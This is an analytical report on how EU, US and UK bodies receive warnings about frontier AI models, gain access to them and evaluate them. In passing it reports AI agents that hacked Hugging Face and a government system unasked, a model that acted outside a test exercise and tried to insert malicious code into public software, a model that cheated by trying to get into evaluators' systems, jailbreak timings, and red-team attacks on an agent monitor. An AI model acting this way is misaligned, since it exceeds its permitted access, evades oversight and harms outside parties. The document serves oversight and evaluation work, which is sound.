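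Both breaches became known because an agent had entered someone else's computers. If OpenAI had stopped the tests after the alert of 27 June, the AI Office might never have heard of the problem. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, and it sets no separate deadline for reporting one. A developer may have to update its model report after a near miss, but a research model that never goes on sale may not have one. Otherwise, near misses mainly appear as background data in reports of incidents that did happen.

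Outside investigators often see only what the developer asks them to examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit research group, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face breach, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. That period excluded the signs in May and June. An embedded evaluator might have noticed and reported those signs at the time, if the company's terms allowed it to see security alerts and report them.

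### Channels that do not depend on the developer

The scientific panel that advises the AI Office can send the office a qualified alert. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must include a contact at the developer, the facts and the panel's reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) also requires a simple majority of members to support the alert. The panel can have up to 60 members, so as many as 31 may have to agree.

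The AI Office then has two weeks to close the alert or use its powers, which include evaluating the model. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and a request for more information makes it incomplete again. Before acting, the AI Office must inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.

A qualified alert is probably the least likely of all these warnings to be a false alarm, since dozens of independent experts have looked at it. But the panel has little inside information. Its members can't work for a developer, and a third of the panel must authorise any request for a company's documents. The AI Office then takes up to two weeks to decide whether the request is justified, and the developer needs time to answer. An alert based on such documents could easily take more than a month from the first suspicion to a decision by the AI Office. Under the regulation, experts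 are also paid only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they would not be paid for preparing an alert on their own initiative.

高 describes three routes that the Commission has opened for individuals and companies to contact it directly. Anyone can complain about a suspected breach of the Act. Businesses that build on a model can complain if its developer neglects duties such as documentation and security. People who work with a developer can use a confidential whistleblower tool. The Act sets no fixed deadline for the Commission to answer a complaint.

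Whistleblowers are the most likely source of warnings about a model still in training. An engineer who disagreed with the decision of 27 June could have reported it weeks before Hugging Face noticed anything. But someone must be willing to risk their job, and a single employee may misread a problem that colleagues have already fixed. The Code mentions a ban on retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture, though EU whistleblower law may give some staff stronger protection.

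Outside researchers and victims have no deadlines, so their warnings arrive whenever they find something. Hugging Face published its discovery before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible, and Amazon reported on Claude Fable 5 before the American suspension in June. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories of the Code must look for such findings in the media, research papers and incident databases. A published discovery can therefore begin the period within which the developer must submit its own report.

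Evaluators can also test released models without waiting for a warning. OpenAI's post on the breach cited UK AISI's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to carry out long and complex cyber operations. This testing gives evaluators control over the tests they run, but it starts only after release and misses internal models. It also requires staff, and the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned in 2025 that nobody at the AI Office had the job of scanning frontier AI development. They recommended a special unit for it.

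### Deciding which warnings to test

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 people when its powers took effect. The unit can't run a full evaluation for every warning, so it needs a quick way to triage them.

Evaluators can start by checking whether they can reproduce the result. This may take only a day or two if the warning includes the model version, the prompts and the tools. But they shouldn't dismiss a rare behaviour just because they don't see it again. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs, there is about a 90% chance that it won't happen in ten runs. Evaluators need about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

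Evaluators should also ask how much the model adds to what people can already do with public models. If an older model helps an attacker just as much, a full evaluation of the new one will probably change little. The best comparison is with the last fully evaluated model, because small gains compound across releases. After three releases, each 1.4 times better than the one before, the model is 2.7 times better.

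The Hugging Face breach was weak evidence of a new ability. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested that frontier models could carry out this kind of attack. It was more surprising that the agents did it unasked and that OpenAI's controls failed to stop them. An evaluator would have learned little from repeating the usual hacking tests, and more from examining how the model behaved under pressure and how well the company contained it.

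Severity also matters, and the harm already done is a poor measure of it. The Medicare breach seems to have caused little direct damage, but an agent with a harmless research task had hacked a government system, and the same behaviour in a hospital's live systems could have been far worse. Evaluators therefore need to consider what harm could plausibly happen next time and whether anyone could undo it. If a developer will publish a model's weights next week, evaluators should assess a warning about that model first, because published weights can't be recalled.

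Which tests evaluators run depends on whether the warning concerns the model's safeguards or its underlying ability. Evaluators can test the safeguards alone if they have already tested the model thoroughly and a user has found a way past its refusals. In that case, the developer may also be able to fix the flaw quickly. If the ability itself seems new, evaluators need to run the full set of tests with proper elicitation.

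CyberScoop reported that OpenAI found its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the settings used in ChatGPT. That is good news for the public product, but it may not be enough at scale. After a hundredfold drop, a behaviour that had occurred once in 1,000 runs would still occur about ten times in a million. The finding also offers little reassurance about internal tests run without those settings.

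False alarms can take up a substantial share of a small unit's time. Suppose the AI Office receives 100 warnings a year, of which five are real, and each full evaluation occupies six people for three weeks. If triage lets through a fifth of the false warnings, the unit will run 19 needless evaluations and spend about a fifth of its working year on them. If triage lets through only one in twenty, that share falls to about a twentieth. Even if two people spent two days checking each warning, the stricter filter would save more time than the checks took. But it could also reject some of the five real warnings, so the unit should keep rejected warnings on file and reopen them if someone else sends a similar report.

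## Getting access to the model

Once evaluators decide that a warning deserves a full test, they need access to the model. If it is sold to the public, they can open an account and start the same day. But some of the most worrying warnings concern models that only the developer's staff or a few partners can use. Evaluators may also need a version that does not refuse requests, or access to the weights. Arranging access in these cases takes time.

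The British and American governments get access to models by agreement with developers, while the EU can order a developer to provide it. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Some government evaluators have received a model before its release, while others have waited months.

### Voluntary agreements

CAISI and UK AISI both have standing arrangements with developers, so they should not have to negotiate confidentiality and security from scratch for every model. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI had made agreements with CAISI in 2024, so the new ones brought the number of developers to five. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House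 pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had renegotiated the two earlier agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

The agreements cover testing before and after release, including in classified facilities. Developers often give CAISI a version with weaker safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, report that UK AISI evaluated 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The two numbers aren't quite comparable, since CAISI may have evaluated some models more than once.

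Developers have their own reasons to take part. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) argues that they help define what counts as safe AI and look responsible to customers. These incentives are probably strongest when a developer expects the result to be good or to stay private. They are weaker when a model looks dangerous and a rival is about to launch, which is when a government most needs access.

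CAISI also has no permanent legal standing, as SecureWorld points out, and its new director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had been asked to answer informally to a White House office. By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Closer ties to the White House may speed up access to models, because developers will find it harder to refuse, but may also lead companies and foreign governments to suspect that politics has influenced a finding.

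The public learns much less about this work than it did in the spring. The Commerce Department took details of the three new agreements off its website in May without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out Order 14409, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited by Gizmodo. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office took up the matter that month, noting that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers. In November, CAISI had still not resumed publishing and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

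If CAISI finds that a new model can attack power grids but neither publishes the result nor shares it privately with the AI Office, the AI Office can't use it to decide which model to examine first. The AI Office then has to seek its own access and repeat the work.

### The 30-day request

Order 14409 created another route to access for models that score above the secret threshold for hacking ability. The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency lead it, and the Commerce Department has only a consulting role. Under the Federal Register text, a developer can give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government must protect the developer's secrets and guard against misuse by its own staff. The developer and the government jointly choose which partners get the model early.

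The order caps access at 30 days and sets no minimum. A draft had asked for 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. With about 49 days between a leading lab's frontier releases, officials with a 90-day window would often have still been testing one model when its successor arrived. The 30-day window avoids this but leaves little room for delay. If security checks take a week, evaluators lose almost a quarter of their time.

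The framework for carrying out the request is almost entirely secret. In August the White House would not say when companies would start using it, Constantin reported. The White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages in September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. The pages did show that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, were involved. Around the start of November, the administration declined to release key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's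 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long agencies have typically had a model, which version they received, or whether any developer has refused access.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, accepts that the government should keep secret any details that attackers could use. But it argues that officials could withhold only those details and publish safer information, such as the definition of a covered model. The length and type of access are probably safe to publish too. An attacker gains little from learning that the NSA had a model for 12 days, while an outside expert could use that fact to judge how thorough the tests were.

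It is also unclear how free developers are to refuse. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but Semafor reported that in June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to users the government had approved. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment with the White House that includes independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The commitment would extend outside scrutiny to Meta and Nvidia, which were not among CAISI's five developers.

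### What the AI Office can demand

The EU's route takes longer to describe, but a developer can't simply decline. It can have up to five steps:

1. The AI Office asks the developer for documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act.
2. It consults the AI Board.
3. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the company's own tests and safeguards.
4. The Commission adopts a decision requesting access, with reasons, a deadline and a warning about fines.
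5. The developer provides the access, and the AI Office or experts appointed by the Commission test the model.

The AI Office has publicly begun with information requests, sending the first on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their extra duties. This is a sensible start for a small office, which can send the same questions to many companies at once and use the answers to choose which models to test.

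In an urgent case, the AI Office may be able to skip the information request. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an evaluation. To check whether a developer is obeying the law, the AI Office must first find that the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. To investigate a systemic risk at EU level, for example after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, it doesn't have to meet that condition. It still has to consult the Board, but it doesn't need the Board's consent.

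Article 92 sets no time limit for the consultation or the dialogue. The dialogue is optional and could save time if the developer's own tests answer the main question. It could also let an unwilling developer stall, so the AI Office should set an end date before the dialogue begins. Suppose the office takes the full two weeks allowed after a qualified alert, consults the Board during that time and then gives the developer two weeks to provide access. Testing would begin four weeks after the alert, more than halfway to the developer's next frontier release.

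The European Commission can demand very broad access to a model. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, mentions access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. Evaluators may also inspect and change the system's state while they interact with it. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. Its decision must specify the technical means and the time limit, and it may set minimum connection speeds. Without a minimum speed, a developer could technically comply by providing a connection so slow that the tests would take months.

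The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what evaluators do, but only as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. If a developer can read the test questions, it can train the next model on them or guess what the regulator suspects.

The Commission sets the deadline, so it could in principle demand access within days. A developer can open a programming interface quickly, but moving a large model's weights to a secure government facility takes much longer because it requires suitable hardware and a good deal of preparation. The Commission could reasonably set separate deadlines, requiring black-box access almost immediately and white-box access a few weeks later.

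Appointing outside experts can cause another delay. The Commission may pick members of the scientific panel directly or choose from a standing list. Without a list, it may have to run a call for applications or a procurement procedure. It must also consider any contracts an expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. That could be a problem for groups like METR and Apollo Research, which know the models well because they have worked with the companies. The regulation doesn't automatically disqualify them, but a developer can object to an expert's appointment. The evaluation doesn't have to stop while the Commission considers the objection.

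The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access, but it must first give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, and a fine doesn't itself give evaluators access to the model. The Commission can also order interim measures in urgent cases, but only if it has prima facie evidence that the developer broke the law.

The other limit is that a developer can argue Article 92 doesn't apply until launch, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The argument would be even stronger for a research model that the developer never intends to sell, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. So evaluators may well get access sooner through the voluntary agreements, which have no legal force, than through the EU's binding powers.

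### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators can see such internal models if the developer agrees. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains that these evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, where they can inspect its systems, read its documents and question its staff. Inspectors already work this way in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

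In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. Although they had desks in the building, they couldn't query the main model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There were so many records that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

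In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to an ongoing arrangement, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. Charnock and colleagues want outside assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Under their proposal, evaluators would get what they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse, and they could take serious concerns to the board and, if that fails, to a government body.

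An ongoing arrangement could save a great deal of time, because the two sides negotiate the terms once and the evaluators already know the systems when something goes wrong. An evaluator who had worked at OpenAI since the spring could have started investigating the Hugging Face breach the day staff linked it to the company's agents.

However, the proposal focuses on how a company uses AI internally, including how it monitors agents, what limits it places on them, and whether models behave as intended. An evaluator who spends three months on these questions may learn little about whether the next model can help build a pathogen, because assessing that requires different tests and experts. Embedded assessments therefore complement pre-deployment evaluation but can't replace it. The same contract could cover both.

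Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer can also narrow the scope, as OpenAI did when it limited the breach investigation to one week of events, or decline to renew. The contract should specify who may end it and on what grounds, and ideally require a public explanation. Otherwise the evaluators may hesitate to publish a harsh report just before a launch.

The European AI Office has also set up a registration survey for a workshop on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk. The survey asks participants about their experience with evaluating risk. Regulation 2026/1755 lets the Commission demand the same access that employees have, so it could probably order a similar arrangement for a particular evaluation. A permanent presence would be harder to justify under Article 92, because each evaluation needs a specific purpose.

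### Why some evaluators waited longer

Access varied widely in September 2026, even for models released in the same week. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited months for Anthropic's Mythos but received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra almost at once. UK AISI reportedly received no early access to Mythos 5.1. The dates below come mainly from two articles in The Next Web, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* and *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

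| Evaluator | Model | When it got access |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Mythos preview | April, the month Anthropic announced it |
| UK AISI | GPT-6 Astra | Before the public release on 3 September |
| UK AISI | Mythos 5.1 | Reportedly not before the limited release on 1 September |
| ENISA | GPT-6 Astra | Within about a week of the public release |
| ENISA | Mythos 5 | September, about five months after Anthropic announced the preview |

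The contrast between ENISA's two cases is partly misleading. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra to the public, so ENISA needed little more than OpenAI's cooperation, whereas Anthropic had never made Mythos generally available. ENISA also received Mythos 5, a later version than the one announced in April, so five months is how long it waited for any Mythos model. By the time the Commission confirmed ENISA's access on 10 September, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, leaving ENISA one version behind.

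Negotiations took up much of the wait. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, citing Bloomberg, dates Anthropic's first offer to late May. The two sides then argued for months about the nature and scope of the access. ENISA joined about 200 organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for approved users, and may use the model only for defensive purposes. Its access is closer to a trusted customer's than to what the Commission could demand under Article 92. Neither side has said which safeguards the tested version had.

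The American government caused part of the delay. In June it barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic had to switch off both models worldwide. The suspension lasted 18 days, about a sixth of the time between the first offer and the start of testing. After it ended on 30 June, Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations, so the government may have delayed ENISA for much longer than 18 days. The public record doesn't show how much of the later delay was Anthropic's choice.

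The lack of secure facilities on the European side is a less convincing explanation. ENISA and the Commission are building a secure testing platform with the EU's Joint Research Centre, due by the end of 2026. ENISA began testing before the platform was finished, so it can't have been essential for this kind of access. Its absence may still have made Anthropic more cautious about the terms, and would matter far more if the Commission asked for the model's weights.

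UK AISI's case is harder to attribute to the June order or a lack of facilities. The institute had tested the Mythos preview in April, and the June restrictions had formally ended two months before Mythos 5.1 came out. That same week, OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6 Astra before launch. The Financial Times reported that comparable American organisations did receive Mythos 5.1, and that British officials saw Anthropic as falling into line with the Trump administration. Anthropic has not explained its decision. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to approved users, which makes political pressure a plausible reason but doesn't prove it.

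Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects more such cases because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". That seems too confident after one refusal, when another American company had cooperated days earlier. But UK AISI can't plan its work around a model it may never receive. If a developer refuses access a week before launch, even a successful appeal may leave only a few days for tests.

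Each cause of delay needs its own remedy. Legal powers help when a company refuses access, and a secure laboratory helps when a company has real doubts about where its model will go. Neither overcomes an American export order. If the Commission had demanded Mythos 5 during the June suspension, Anthropic would have had to choose between breaking American law and risking an EU fine. An embedded evaluator without American citizenship would also have lost access, because the order applied even to some of Anthropic's own employees. Only an agreement between governments that exempted official evaluators would have preserved their access.

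### The security case for limiting access

Developers have good reasons to be careful about giving access. Every outside organisation with access to a model gives attackers another way in, and evaluators often want the most dangerous version. An attacker who steals the password to a model without safeguards can use exactly the abilities that the evaluators were worried about, and stolen weights are worse because nobody can switch them off.

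Hurel and colleagues wrote their framework for RUSI, a British defence think tank, after three workshops with specialists from AI companies, evaluators and governments. They identify seven risks:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- compromised credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended.

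Their matrix rates the severity of each risk for six types of access, from sending queries to inspecting the model's internals, training data or computing infrastructure. Google supported the project, which considered only private evaluators and independent researchers. The ratings therefore don't directly settle what access a government regulator should get, though most of the risks would be the same.

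The risk of a leak also grows with the number of evaluators holding the weights. If ten organisations each had a 1% chance of leaking a model's weights in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be nearly 10%. A developer that would trust any one of them could still reasonably refuse to send weights to all ten.

This argument is much stronger for weights than for queries. Anthropic had already admitted about 200 organisations to Project Glasswing, so giving one government agency similar access could have added little to the overall risk. The developer can also watch for unusual use and cut off a connection within minutes. Evaluators who only need to send prompts should therefore get access quickly, even if access to the weights takes longer.

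Many risks also have practical solutions. The RUSI framework recommends giving each person only the access needed for the task, ending it on a set date, and planning for an attacker to get in somewhere. It assigns some controls to the developer, some to the evaluator and some to both. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators can inspect the most sensitive systems in the developer's own building, so that weights and internal records never leave it. Evaluators working on-site may come across trade secrets unrelated to their task, so companies can supervise them, check their backgrounds and require a waiting period before they join a competitor.

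The hardest conflict is over logging, because a developer that records every query can detect the use of a stolen password but can also see the regulator's tests. The Commission should keep its own records and monitor them for intruders if it orders the developer to stop logging. Alternatively, an independent party could hold encrypted logs that the developer may open only after a suspected breach. Either arrangement would take time to build, so the Commission should prepare it before an urgent case arises.

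Developers can also use security as an excuse, and an outsider may find it hard to tell when they are doing so. It helps to ask what specific risk the requested access would create and which control would reduce it. A developer with a real concern should be able to answer both questions and suggest a safer alternative, such as on-site testing. If a developer offers no alternative, or refuses an evaluator the access it already gives to paying customers, security probably isn't the main reason.

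### The promised British law

In 2024 the British government promised binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that year that a bill would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal obligations. By early December 2026 no such law had passed, and UK AISI still depended on companies to offer their models.

The Mythos 5.1 case renewed the pressure to make testing mandatory. The Next Web quotes Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, who called for this change and said that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth". The government did not criticise Anthropic. A spokesperson said that UK AISI was still working closely with the company, and cited the recent test of GPT-6 Astra.

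There is a reasonable case for the voluntary approach. UK AISI has tested dozens of models without legal powers, and developers may share more with a helpful research partner than with a regulator that could punish them. Miles Brundage, who led the paper *Frontier AI Auditing*, considers UK AISI more capable overall than CAISI, which gives companies a practical reason to want its advice. Under a compulsory system, companies might also send lawyers to meetings that engineers now attend. But the argument depends on companies continuing to cooperate on the most dangerous models, and Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable at hacking.

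A law could preserve most of this cooperation by keeping the current agreements and adding a power to use when a developer refuses. To be useful, the law would have to apply before release and require access within days. It would also need to cover models that a company offers only to selected partners or uses internally, since a duty tied to public sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1. Enforcement against an American company would remain difficult, especially if the US government had told it not to share the model. A bill introduced in early 2027 would normally take months to pass through Parliament, so UK AISI will probably have to negotiate access to at least the next few frontier models.

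## Running the tests: how long each kind takes

Evaluators who have a working model and a ready-made test can get a first score within hours. A result a regulator could rely on usually takes weeks, because people have to prepare the test properly and check what the model did.

### From a question to a report

Suppose a warning suggests that a new model would let someone with little training take over a company's network. Evaluators first turn this into a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what tools they have and what older models already make possible. They then choose tasks that fit the threat model. The AI Security Institute has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others. If the attacker is a novice, the prompts should be ones a novice would write.

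Next, the evaluators set up the model by connecting it to software tools, deciding how much computation it may use on each task and isolating the test from real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that was not fully isolated. UK AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, as it normally did in cyber tests at the time, and in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard.

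The next step is elicitation, in which evaluators try different prompts, tools and scaffolds on practice tasks. They keep these tasks separate from the scored ones because tuning the setup on scored tasks could lead them to overestimate the model. When time is short, they are more likely to underestimate it because they stop before finding the best setup.

After the scored runs, evaluators read the transcripts, the records of what the model did at each step. A failure may come from a refusal or a software fault, and an apparent success from cheating. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute described a cyber task that its staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model persistently tried to cheat, including by running code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. A score of zero alone would not have revealed the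 faulty task or the model's behaviour.

Finally, the evaluators interpret the results and write the report. Depending on the threat, they compare the model with human experts, novices or older models. Colleagues review the conclusions before the report goes to the developer or a government.

### How long each method takes

Before February 2025, the AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing, in which a worrying result in a quick test leads to a slower one. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. Tests with manual elicitation and some expert probing take one to two weeks, and the most thorough tests take several weeks. These figures are old, but few evaluators have published any. The table combines them with more recent cases and some estimates.

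| Method | Approximate time | What takes longest |
|---|---|---|
| Existing question sets and task suites | Hours to days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and a report | Checking the results |
| Agent tasks and cyber ranges | Days to weeks | Elicitation and long runs |
| Expert testing of safeguards | Days to weeks | Experts' time |
| New tests for deception or sabotage | 6 weeks to 3 months | Designing the tests and ruling out other explanations |
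| Trials with human participants | Months | Recruiting people and running sessions |

Question sets are fast because software can submit thousands of questions at once and another model can grade the answers. But the institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, partly because they don't resemble real use. It also left open how often a light test misses a danger that a deeper one would find. If that happens often, a tiered system will save time but miss some of the models it is meant to catch.

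Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks that a model has to attack in many linked steps. Testing a model on one takes longer than testing it on single tasks, because one early mistake can end an attempt and a good scaffold makes a large difference over a long attack. An evaluator that already has a finished range could probably run it within days, but that doesn't include the time needed to build one.

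Testing safeguards takes longer as the safeguards improve. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported how long the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose about 40-fold between two model generations, from minutes to several hours. Another 40-fold increase would turn seven hours into 280, or seven working weeks for one expert, so a week of failed attempts would be much weaker evidence that no jailbreak exists.

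New behaviour tests are harder to schedule. UK AISI discovered the incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026 and published its investigation of the model's motives and alignment about three months later, on 23 October (AISI, 2026). Staff were also rebuilding the institute's test environment during that time, so the investigation alone might have been faster. Reviewing existing tests also takes time. In November, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set aside six weeks for the non-profit's staff to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviours such as deception. That is nearly as long as the seven-week gap between a leading lab's frontier releases.

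Human trials measure uplift, meaning how much better people perform a task with the model than with existing tools such as a search engine. Participants do harmless tasks that require similar skills to the dangerous ones. Suppose 20% of novices succeed with a search engine and evaluators want to detect a rise to 40% with the model. They need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding the difference. If a laboratory can take 20 people a week, the sessions for all of the roughly 160 participants take eight weeks, not counting recruitment, ethical review and analysis.

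A trial like this will usually finish after the developer has released a newer model. It can still show which scores on a quick test correspond to real help for a novice, and evaluators can then use the quick test on later models.

### Why the EU Code suggests 20 business days

Appendix 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires developers to give evaluation teams, including independent outside evaluators, enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. The wording allows a shorter period when a test is simple and well established, and a longer one when it is new.

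The Code doesn't explain the 20-day figure, but it is a plausible length for the work. Testing a model on an existing set of agent tasks could take three days for setup, five for elicitation, three for the scored runs, five for reading transcripts and repeating faulty runs, and four for interpretation and the report, which leaves no slack. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones, build special scaffolds or rerun failed tests. They can find obvious weaknesses, but they have low confidence in a reassuring result. Developers have often allowed much less than 20 days.

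A longer window also has drawbacks. Twenty business days is four weeks, more than half the typical gap between releases, and the developer has to assign staff to support the evaluators. The developer may also keep changing the model during that time, so the evaluators could end up with a careful report on a version that nobody will use. They could reduce this risk by starting with an early version and reserving the last week to repeat the most important tests on the final one.

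Some models don't need the full period. The Code relaxes the requirements for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed a full assessment. The new model must score at most negligibly higher on light benchmarks and must not create any materially different risk scenario. The exemption is sensible for small or cheap models, but a new flagship will rarely qualify, since developers release flagships mainly because they score higher.

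### What ten attempts can establish

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026, illustrates how much uncertainty remains after a demanding test. A checkpoint (a version saved during development) of Claude Mythos Preview attempted two cyber ranges ten times each. It completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours, in six of its ten attempts. It completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three.

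Six successes in ten don't mean that the true success rate is 60%. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the range of rates reasonably compatible with the result. With n attempts, an observed success rate p and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs from

(p + z²/2n − z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

to the same expression with a plus sign before the square root. For p = 0.6 and n = 10, this gives 0.57 ± 0.26, or about 31% to 83%. For three successes in ten, it gives about 11% to 60%. The table shows what happens if evaluators run more attempts and observe the same rates, or see no successes at all.

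| Attempts | 60% succeed | 30% succeed | None succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31–83% | 11–60% | 0–28% |
| 40 | 45–74% | 18–45% | 0–9% |
| 100 | 50–69% | 22–40% | 0–4% |

Running four times as many attempts roughly halves the width of the range of plausible success rates, provided some attempts succeed. Evaluators can run attempts in parallel if the developer permits enough traffic, so testing need not take four times as long. But someone has to pay for the extra attempts and check the transcripts. AISI used up to 100 million tokens (small pieces of text) per attempt. At an assumed average price of $5 per million tokens, ten attempts of that size would cost $5,000 and a hundred would cost $50,000, for one model on one cyber range.

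Whether more attempts are worth the money depends on the decision. Ten are enough to show that the model can complete the attack, because it has already done so. Even an 11% success rate, the low end of the estimate for Cooling Tower, would give an attacker about a two-thirds chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, though a failed attempt might alert the victim. The test networks had no active defenders, so a more precise success rate on them wouldn't show how the model would do against a defended network. The extra money might be better spent on a more realistic test network.

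Comparing two models takes more attempts. An earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, while the later one completed it in six of ten. If both had a true success rate of 45%, a gap at least that large in either direction would still appear about 26% of the time. Evaluators would need roughly 40 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 60%. The success on Cooling Tower makes it more plausible that the later checkpoint was better. Partial scores also help, because a model that completes 22 of 32 steps is clearly different from one that stops at the third, even if both fail.

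A negative result needs more time for two reasons. First, ten failed attempts are still compatible with a success rate of up to 28%, which few people would call safe. Rare behaviour is even easier to miss. The most serious case in the Mythos 5 incident, an attempt to slip malicious code into public software, occurred in only one of the 43 runs. If that was its true rate, ten runs would have missed it almost 80% of the time.

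Second, running more attempts with a poor setup makes the measurement more precise, but it still understates what the model can do. AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter cyber tasks to keep results comparable over time. Under that limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell short of a perfect score on one of the six longest tasks. Without the limit, it solved that task every time. Before concluding that a model lacks a capability, evaluators therefore have to try better prompts, better tools and larger budgets until results stop improving. They can stop after one success if they are trying to show that the model has the capability, once they have confirmed that it didn't cheat or find the answer somewhere.

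### Models that recognise a test

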